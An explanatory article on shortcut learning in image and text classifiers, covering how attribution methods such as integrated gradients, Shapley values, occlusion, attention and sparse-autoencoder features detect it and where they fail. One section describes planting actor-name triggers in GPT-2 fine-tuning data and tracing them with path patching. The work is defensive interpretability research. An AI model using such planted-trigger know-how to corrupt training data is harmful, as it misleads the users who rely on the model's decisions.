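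Using simpler networks did not help, and neither did counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. In one test, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's estimate of the probability that the negative patient had the disease rose from about one in a million to roughly one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent".

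*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) tried to remove the known cues by excluding age differences and low-resolution images and cropping the X-rays to the lungs, but the networks still learned to recognise where each X-ray came from. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for COVID-19 imaging, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason.

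The problem continued after the pandemic. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell four widely used X-ray datasets apart almost perfectly from the images alone. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites tests across the same four datasets in which no architecture consistently handled a change of source. *RoentMod* (2026) found that newer models that look for many conditions at once also use signs of one disease as a shortcut to another. It also found that adding real X-rays edited to include a synthetic disease to the training data removed this shortcut.

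### Why ordinary test splits missed the cues

In all these cases, the cue was in the data before training, so a random split left it in the test data too. Splitting the data more carefully did not help. In the Mount Sinai and NIH data, Zech and colleagues kept all of a patient's X-rays on the same side of the split, and Watson and colleagues did the same with the claims in each judgment. Voznyuk and Grabovoy did so with near-duplicate documents, which changed RoBERTa's average score by only 0.005. These precautions stop a classifier from recognising patients or texts it has already seen, but they do not affect a feature that marks a whole class.

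Collecting the data differently can help. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. The pneumonia experiment shows that this is not enough. Both hospitals supplied both kinds, but a ninefold difference in their pneumonia rates still misled the network. The performance gap between familiar and new data closed only when the rates were equal.

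A developer without outside data can still run an easy check by testing a model that has no access to the real content. Examples are the surface probe, which was not given the words, and the hospital rule, which did not use the X-ray. If such a model scores nearly as well as the classifier, the test set cannot show that the classifier has learned the task.

Testing a classifier on data from elsewhere exposes a shortcut only if the cue is absent or different there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex almost as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones, so a COVID-19 classifier that relied on sex might pass an external test. Chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, are a similar problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* calls them a typical shortcut for classifiers that detect the condition. Most hospitals treat it in much the same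 way, so a classifier that relies on drains may do well on their X-rays. But as Zech and colleagues point out, it could miss patients who arrive at an emergency department with a collapsed lung and no drain.

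## How does attribution analysis show which features decide?

Someone must suspect a cue, such as line breaks or a marker in the corner of an X-ray, before they can test whether a classifier relies on it. Attribution analysis can suggest which cues to test by scoring how much each part of a single input contributed to a trained classifier's output.

Attribution methods differ because "contributed" has no single mathematical meaning. Most compare the input with a baseline that represents the absence of information, such as a black picture for an image classifier. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should report the ones they make.

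### Gradients and integrated gradients

Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's output for one class, given an input *x* with features *x*₁ to *x*_d. The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and a common variant multiplies that slope by the feature's value:

gradientᵢ = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ

gradient × inputᵢ = *x*ᵢ · ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ

Both take little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features. In a linear classifier, gradient times input is the feature's weight times its value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the score. In a neural network, the slope gives only the effect of a tiny change in the feature, and it can be zero for a feature that matters a lot.

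*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a network with one input, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), to show that the gradient can be zero for a feature that determined the output. The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays level. At *x* = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though the input alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Confident classifiers often have the same problem. When a two-class classifier gives a probability of 99.99%, the slope of that probability is close to zero for every feature, including a shortcut that settled the decision. Analysts can reduce the problem by explaining the score that the network converts into a probability, instead of the probability itself.

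Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input, then multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

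A computer replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline for which the output is near zero.
2. Create a series of evenly spaced inputs between the baseline and the real input.
3. Compute the gradient at each one.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ.
5. Check that the attributions of all features add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. The example needs more than 20 steps. If the software counts the slope at the bend as zero, 20 steps give a total of 0.90 and 300 give 0.993.

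They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves replacements under different sets of conditions. The method still requires a choice of baseline, and Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice can change the attributions, using the function *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1). Each feature receives ½ with a baseline of (0, 0), but with a baseline of (1, 0) the second feature receives 1 and the first receives 0, because only the second feature changes along the line from the baseline to the point.

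In text, the features are words, but a network represents each word as a list of hundreds of numbers. The analyst computes an attribution for each number, then combines these attributions into one score per word. Adding them preserves the sign, which shows whether the word counted for or against the class, while taking their Euclidean norm discards it.

### Shapley values and occlusion

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several attribution methods together around it under the name SHAP. Suppose an analyst reveals the features to the classifier one at a time, in random order, and records how much the output changes when feature *i* appears. The average change over all possible orders is the feature's Shapley value:

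φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that does not include *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the output when the classifier has only the features in *S*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. Calculating the values exactly requires the output for each of 2^d sets, more than a million for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore evaluates a sample of the sets and estimates the values with a weighted linear regression.

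Most classifiers cannot run with features missing, so the analyst needs a rule for filling them in. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the expected output given the known features, but they often approximate it by treating the features as independent. This approximation can change how much credit a shortcut receives. Suppose a shortcut feature and a core feature are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and agree in 90% of examples, and the classifier outputs the shortcut's value and ignores the core feature. For an input where both are +1, knowing only the core feature raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, because the shortcut is probably +1 too. The Shapley values are then 0.6 for the shortcut and 0.4 for the core feature, even though the classifier never uses the core feature. Filling in missing features independently gives values of 1 and 0.

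Independent filling is therefore the better choice for finding out what a classifier relies on, but it tests the classifier on combinations of feature values that may never occur in reality. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers still disagree about the method. Some recommend it for almost all purposes, while others reject it for risk management because of these implausible inputs.

Occlusion is the simplest method. It removes one feature, or replaces it with a baseline value, and measures how far the output falls. With *N* for the full set of features,

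occlusionᵢ = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

This is a counterfactual test applied to each feature in turn. It needs only one extra run of the classifier per feature, but it measures each feature's effect only when all the others are present. That makes it unreliable when features duplicate each other, as the middle column of this table shows. All calculations use a baseline of zero, and the last two columns give one score for each of two features.

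| Method | 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at *x* = 2 | Either feature is enough: 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) at (1, 1) | Both features are needed: *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley value | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

When either of two features is enough to produce an output of 1, occlusion gives both a score of zero, because removing either one leaves the output at 1. A classifier that has learned a shortcut and a core feature equally well could therefore appear to use neither. Watson and colleagues' classifier of tribunal claims had a similar redundancy, since other phrases could largely replace the ones that gave away the outcome.

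Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in the table, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at the point (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits only *x*₁, because it is the smaller number all along the line from zero. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output stays at zero until both features have been added. Sundararajan and colleagues consider preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective.

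### Why attention weights are a weaker guide

Many language models contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. A head's attention weights determine how much it takes from each position, and they add up to 1. Because the model already computes these weights, they look like a ready-made attribution.

A large attention weight shows that a head took a lot of information from a word, but not whether that information affected the decision. A word can also influence the output without receiving much attention. In the recurrent networks that were common before transformers, for example, it could do so through the network's memory.

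In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. They also shuffled the weights and searched for very different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that attention did not correlate consistently with either measure, and that many alternative sets of weights produced similar outputs. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and found them a noisy guide to importance. A gradient-based ranking often predicted the effect of changing a weight better than the weight's size did.

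Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation in every case, and proposed tests for when it is usable. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned simple recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A transformer has many heads in many layers, so the weights of any one head give an even less complete account of its decision. Attention may still be good enough to identify candidate words for further testing.

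### Measuring dominance

A list of attributions does not yet show whether a few features dominate. To measure that, the analyst takes the absolute value of each attribution *a*ᵢ and divides it by the total, which gives shares *p*ᵢ that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = |*a*ᵢ| / Σ|*a*ⱼ|

The top-*k* share is the sum of the *k* largest values of *p*ᵢ. It is easy to interpret, but it depends on the choice of *k*. The effective number of features avoids that choice:

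*N*_eff = 1 / Σ*p*ᵢ²

If one feature has a share of 0.90 and ten others have 0.01 each, the squared shares add up to 0.811, and the effective number of features, which is 1 divided by that sum, is about 1.2. If ten features have equal shares, the squares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is 10. The top-1 share is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second.

Entropy, −Σ*p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, also measures concentration. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives another effective number, which weights small shares more heavily. It is again 10 for ten equal features, but about 1.7 for the uneven case.

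These numbers depend on how the analyst divides the input. If a tokenizer splits a trigger word into four pieces with equal attributions, the effective number rises from 1 to 4 although the classifier still relies on a single word. Summing the pieces' attributions first avoids this. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so two large attributions that cancel each other look as important as two that support the same decision.

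Attribution can be concentrated within each example without being concentrated across the dataset. Suppose that in each of 100 reviews, one word receives all the attribution, so the effective number for each review is 1. If it is always the same word, averaging the shares over the reviews also gives an effective number of 1, and the classifier has a dominant feature. If it is a different word each time, the average gives 100, and the classifier may be responding to whichever opinion word a review contains. An analyst therefore needs both figures to tell whether a classifier depends on a few features. Neither figure shows whether those features are shortcuts, because a core feature can dominate too.

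### Clustering heatmaps

A shortcut may affect only some of the examples in a large dataset, so a person who reads a few dozen explanations can miss it. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find recurring patterns in explanations. They tested it on several classifiers, including one trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs.

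The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and passes it back through the classifier one layer at a time. Each neuron *j* divides its relevance *R*ⱼ among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions *z*ᵢⱼ:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

At the end, every pixel has a relevance, and the relevances add up to the output score. Displayed as a picture, they form a heatmap. SpRAy then proceeds as follows:

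1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps using spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups.
5. Have a person inspect each group.

The analysis found four groups among the PASCAL VOC 2007 classifier's horse pictures. In one group, the evidence was a horse and rider, and in another it was hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, it was a copyright tag near the edge. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's response to horses, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed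 the answer from "car" to "horse".

The classifier that relied on the tag used Fisher vectors, an older technique for summarising images, rather than a neural network. A pretrained deep network that the researchers fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC photographs based its decisions on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. SpRAy revealed a different shortcut in this network's aeroplane class. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of other pictures. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

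The method works best when a shortcut appears in a consistent place, because the clustering compares where the relevance lies. Shortcuts that move around or cover the whole image, such as a scanner's texture, may not form a separate group.

### Comparing attributions with word counts

In text, the position of a word matters less than its identity, so an analyst can compare the words that a classifier relies on with the words that predict labels in the training data. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, scored each pairing of a word *w* and label *y* by its local mutual information:

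LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) · log(*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*))

The logarithm measures how much more likely the label becomes when the word is present, and *p*(*w*, *y*) is how often the two occur together. The score therefore favours frequent words. With three equally common labels, a word that appears with one of them 60% of the time scores 32 times as high as a word that always appears with the same label but is only a hundredth as common. The top 5% of words, which Du and colleagues call the head of the distribution, are mostly function words, punctuation, numbers and negations.

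They then applied integrated gradients to classifiers built on BERT and checked whether the most important word in each training example belonged to the head. It did in 25.3% of MNLI examples and 10.8% of FEVER examples. One of the top three words did in 66.0% and 31.4%, respectively. Du and colleagues interpret these figures as a strong preference for shortcut words, but the figures alone do not establish it, because function words and punctuation make up much of ordinary text, and a word chosen at random would fall in the head far more than 5% of the time.

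In the same study, the most important word usually came from the same one of the two passages, even though both tasks require the classifier to compare them. On MNLI it was in the second sentence in 76% to 96% of examples, depending on the label. On FEVER it was in the claim, rather than the evidence, in 84% to nearly 100%. Crowd workers wrote these second sentences and claims, and their habits, such as using "not" to write a contradiction, left cues to the label.

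Du and colleagues computed the attributions only for the layers they had added after BERT. By that stage, the numbers at each word's position already contain information from the other words. A high score for a position in the claim could therefore partly reflect a comparison with the evidence.

They also used the attributions to estimate how strongly each training example encourages shortcut learning. An example scores higher if one of its two most important words belongs to the head. It also scores higher if its attributions after the first pass through the training data resemble those at the end of training, since networks tend to learn shortcuts early. They later used the score to adjust training.

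### Comparing important words across datasets

A word that is both important and frequent may still be legitimate. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, separated the two kinds by using more than one dataset for the same task. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, whereas "Spielberg" should matter only for films. Their procedure has three steps:

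1. Rank the words by importance. They averaged each word's attention weights in a BERT classifier, weighted by the predicted probability, and lowered the scores of rare words.
2. Apply the same classifier to another dataset, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract one from the other. Words that matter in only one dataset rise to the top.
3. Replace each remaining word with similar ones, such as "bread" with "loaf", and keep it if the classifier's accuracy changes.

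The replacement step is necessary because some words are specific to a subject but still legitimate. "Delicious" matters for restaurants but not for films, yet it expresses an opinion, so replacing it with a synonym should not change the decision.

Three people judged whether each word on the resulting lists really determined the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they considered shortcuts.

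| Reviews | After ranking | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants and other businesses (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For films, most of the improvement came from replacing words, and comparing datasets hardly helped. Attention was an adequate starting point. When Wang and colleagues ranked words by integrated gradients instead, the final figures were 34% for films and 60% for Yelp. In a separate test, they used biographies set up so that gender predicted whether a doctor was a surgeon. Six of the ten highest-ranked words were gendered, such as "she" and "his".

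The 100% for kitchen products means that people judged all the words irrelevant to sentiment. It doesn't measure how many cases the words decided. Most were brands and utensils, such as "Pyrex". When Wang and colleagues hid the shortcut words from the trained classifier, its accuracy on reviews that contained them rose from 99.15% to 99.21%. Either the classifier barely depended on these words, or it could do as well with the other words in the reviews.

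### Tracing a shortcut through a language model

All of these methods connect the output to the input without showing what happens in between. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a planted shortcut through GPT-2. They took two-sentence excerpts from film reviews, inserted one actor's name into some positive training excerpts and another's into some negative ones, and fine-tuned the model to classify the excerpts. The names appeared in only 72 reviews, a frequency of 0.3%.

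That was enough to create a strong shortcut. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original actor to 54.3% with the "bad" actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the "good" one. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified almost every review in which the name was associated with the wrong label.

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible. They ran the model on a review with the "bad" actor, then on the same review with a neutral name of the same length, and stored the activations from the second run. They then repeated the first run, replacing one component's activation with its stored value. If this substantially changed the difference between the "positive" and "negative" scores, the component helped carry the shortcut.

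The largest direct effects came from a few attention heads in the last layers. Further patching showed that these heads depended mainly on the feed-forward part of the first layer, which processes each position separately. The early layer probably adds information about the actor at the name's position, and the late heads then probably copy a label from there to the position where the model gives its answer. Transferring only the activations along this route from the "bad" actor to a neutral name reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews, so a large part of the effect takes other routes.

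The researchers describe this as a decision made before the model has processed the whole review. "Early" refers to the place in the text, since the heads are near the end of the network. In GPT-2, a position cannot use the words after it, so the label information stored at an actor's name cannot reflect a later phrase such as "but I dozed off". The answer position can use the whole review and could in principle give the name little weight, but in this model the heads attended more to the planted name than to other names.

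Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into an attribution method, head-based token attribution. It first selects the set *H* of heads whose outputs strongly favour one label. The score of the word piece at position *i* is then

HTA(*i*) = Σ *A*ᵢ × LD(*x*ᵢ*W*)

where the sum covers the heads in *H*. For each head, *A*ᵢ is the attention from the answer position to position *i*, *x*ᵢ is the information stored at position *i* before that layer, and *W* is the matrix that the head applies when it copies information. LD is the resulting difference between the two label scores. The formula corrects a weakness of raw attention by multiplying how much the head copies by what the copied information does to the decision. If a head gives a name and a full stop equal attention, but only the name carries information about the label, only the name receives a score.

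Head-based attribution separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, ranked the names about as well but left a smaller gap between planted and random names. Head-based attribution needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs at least a thousand. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points. As a causal check, disabling the selected heads reduced that loss to 6 points and changed accuracy with the original actors by less than one point.

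The three methods also differed widely in how concentrated their attributions were on reviews without planted names. The average entropy was 3.47 for head-based attribution, 4.51 for LIME and 5.26 for integrated gradients. If these figures are in bits, they are equivalent to attribution spread evenly over about 11, 23 and 38 word pieces. Since all three methods explained the same model, the differences come from the methods. Comparing how strongly a few features dominate two classifiers is therefore meaningful only if the analyst uses the same method for both.

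Eshuijs and colleagues tested one kind of shortcut in one small model from 2019. They also warn that a model that processes a sentence properly may gather its result at the final full stop, in which case their method would attribute the decision to the full stop.

### Attribution to features inside the network

An analyst can also measure concentration over a network's internal components. Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, recorded the 100 strongest activations in the first convolutional layer for each of 4,000 program files. One of the layer's 96 filters produced the vast majority of these activations. But activation strength doesn't measure how much a feature contributes to the decision, because later layers may give a strong activation little weight. When Coull and Gardner analysed the whole network, they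 found that different features were important, including invalid checksums and security certificates.

An analyst can attribute an output to internal components by applying the same formulas to activations instead of inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe conductance, which extends integrated gradients in this way. It follows the line from the baseline to the input and credits each neuron with the part of the output change that passes through it. The credits for all the neurons in a layer add up to the total change in the output.

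Single neurons are not always convenient units, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations *h* as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Here *b* is a constant, *d*ⱼ is a pattern in the dictionary, and *z*ⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most patterns on any given input. A pattern often corresponds to something that people can name, such as text in Spanish or a medical term. Gradient times input then becomes

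attributionⱼ = *z*ⱼ · (*d*ⱼ · ∇ₕ*f*)

where ∇ₕ*f* is the slope of the output with respect to the layer's activations. The analyst can also set *z*ⱼ to zero and rerun the rest of the network, which is occlusion applied to a pattern. Averaging the results over many inputs gives a ranked list of patterns, and the top-*k* share and effective number apply to it as before.

Attribution to dictionary patterns is particularly useful for shortcuts that no single word carries, such as a passage's layout. Attribution to words might spread the credit for the layout over hundreds of positions, so the effective number of features would be high even if the classifier relied mainly on layout. If the dictionary contains a pattern for that layout, the same reliance appears as one dominant feature, but the effective number rises again if the dictionary splits the layout among several patterns. The sum of the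 patterns never reproduces the activations exactly, so the analyst should report how much of the output depends on the part that the dictionary leaves out.

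## When can an attribution result be trusted?

Suppose a classifier's output is max(*x*₁, *x*₂), the larger of two cues, and both cues equal 1. Occlusion scores each cue at zero because the other keeps the output at 1, so it misses their dominance. The Shapley value splits the credit, giving each cue one half. The same happens with any two features that can each decide the output alone. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes this problem for two internal representations that play an identical role in a prediction.

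Integrated gradients can change abruptly in this situation. If *x*₂ falls to 0.99, then *x*₁ is the larger cue all along the line from zero, so it gets the full attribution of 1 and *x*₂ gets 0. If *x*₁ falls to 0.99 instead, the scores swap. In both cases the Shapley values barely change, to 0.505 for the larger cue and 0.495 for the smaller.

Real data can contain many interchangeable cues. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues sampled, about 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify its source. If a classifier needed only one of those 36 regions, occluding any single region would have no effect, and each would have a Shapley value of 1/36 of the total. The effective number of features would be 36, even though the output depended only on the hospital. A low concentration of attribution therefore does not rule out dominance. Removing all 36 regions together would reveal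 the dominance, but the analyst has to know which regions to group. Searching for such groups can take many tests, since even a 200-word review contains 19,900 pairs of words.

If the analyst fills in missing values from the known ones, credit can also be split between correlated features when the classifier uses only one of them. *MinShap* (2026) describes a trade-off between two families of methods. Shapley values are stable but give credit to redundant features. Methods that measure what a feature adds once the others are known identify the non-redundant features, but their results can be unstable.

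Attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline for the max function is (0, 1), the output is already 1 there, so both cues receive zero from integrated gradients and Shapley values. With a black baseline, integrated gradients always gives a black mark on an image a score of zero, because it multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

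Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary trained network. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut, confirm that the network uses it, and check whether an attribution method finds it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for text by adding examples with invented tokens to three datasets. The additions made each dataset 20% larger, and the tokens determined the labels in one of three ways:

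- **Single token:** one of two tokens is present, and it gives the label.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens give the label only if a further special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

They then tested each network on texts in which only the planted tokens predicted the label. Networks trained with the tokens scored at least 99.7%, and networks trained on the original data scored 50%. This confirmed that the first group used the shortcut and that no other words could have helped.

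The measure of success is precision at *k*, the share of the *k* highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over the test texts. Here *k* is the number of tokens in the shortcut. The table averages the published figures over three datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. An LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
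|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The simplest method was the best for BERT and gradient times input was the worst, while the plain gradient was the worst for the LSTM. Methods that worked for a single-token shortcut did not always work for one with two tokens. A method that passes an easy test on one network may therefore fail on another network or on a slightly harder shortcut.

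Small choices in how the attributions were calculated changed precision considerably. The gradient scores in the table are the Euclidean norm, or length, of each word's gradient values. Averaging those values instead lowered precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative values cancel. For integrated gradients on BERT, precision on a single token in long reviews was 0.59 with a baseline of zeros, 0.99 with the token BERT uses for hidden words, and 0.28 with the token it uses for padding.

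The plain gradient ranks words the same way whether it is computed for the probability or the underlying score, because converting the score into a probability multiplies every word's gradient by the same number. Integrated gradients averages gradients over many points, each with a different multiplier, so its ranking can change.

These results come from one training run per network, and the networks are now old. The planted tokens are also easy to identify, since they don't occur in the original data and the rule linking them to the label always holds. In a summary of the work, also called *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) advise repeating the test for shortcuts based on syntax or word overlap.

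Attribution can fail when the evidence is the absence of a feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied attribution to dictionary patterns inside GPT-2, using pairs of texts with a known difference in sentiment. Attribution located inserted sentiment with an AUC of 0.792, but for deleted sentiment the AUC was 0.520, close to chance. A shortcut can also depend on an absence. If most dog pictures carry a watermark and most cat pictures do not, the lack of a watermark is evidence for "cat", but an attribution map may have nothing to highlight.

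### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for heatmaps. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. The second compares the trained network's heatmaps with those from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. A heatmap that reflects what the network learned should change substantially in both tests.

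Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps did not change as the researchers randomised the weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had been given random weights, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed ranking and the original fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the picture's structure appears in the map even when the gradient is noise.

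Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data, and that guided backpropagation passes when each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that feature-removal methods reliably pass the weight test. But Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass both tests and still be useless for a particular purpose.

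One such purpose is finding shortcuts, which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For comparison, they trained networks that did not rely on any of these signals. They then measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal, on a scale where 1 means identical.

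The four attribution methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 for the tag in dog photographs when the network relied on it, and 0.73 to 0.81 when the network ignored it. An analyst who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. The gap was wider for hand X-rays, at 0.65 to 0.81 compared with 0.46 to 0.61. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

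Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation. It was 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation when participants had not been told about possible shortcuts. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who knew about possible shortcuts, heatmaps still left the median at 3. Only a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance lowered the median to 2.

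*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) countered that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposed a measure for comparing types of explanation.

In the most direct recent challenge, *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The AUC of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 on similar photographs to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals, which shows that they had learned the shortcut.

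For each of five attribution methods, they then divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps resembled the output of an edge detector, and they highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarked images.

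This conclusion needs two qualifications. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which discards the signs, and the 2018 tests had already shown that the signs carry much of the information about the network. A watermark can also affect a network that has not learned it as a cue. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half the images carried one, so some attribution to the watermark was justified. Still, a bright watermark in a heatmap is not good evidence of a learned shortcut.

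Lapuschkin and colleagues found a copyright tag highlighted in heatmaps of horse pictures. Their conclusion that the classifier relied on the tag can be trusted because they also confirmed it by editing the pictures.

### Comparing three models: OSCAR

One way to reduce false alarms is to compare a network's attributions with those of a similar network without the shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a method called OSCAR, which compares three networks: the one under test, a baseline trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex.

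1. Compute an attribution map for every test image with each network.
2. Divide the images into regions and average the attribution within each region.
3. Rank the regions in each image, then take each region's median rank over all images.
4. Compare the three resulting rankings.

The tested network and the attribute predictor might rank regions similarly just because both focus on the middle of the picture. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation. It fits a straight line that predicts each of these two rankings from the baseline's, keeps the errors *e*, and correlates them:

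ρ = corr(*e*_test, *e*_attribute)

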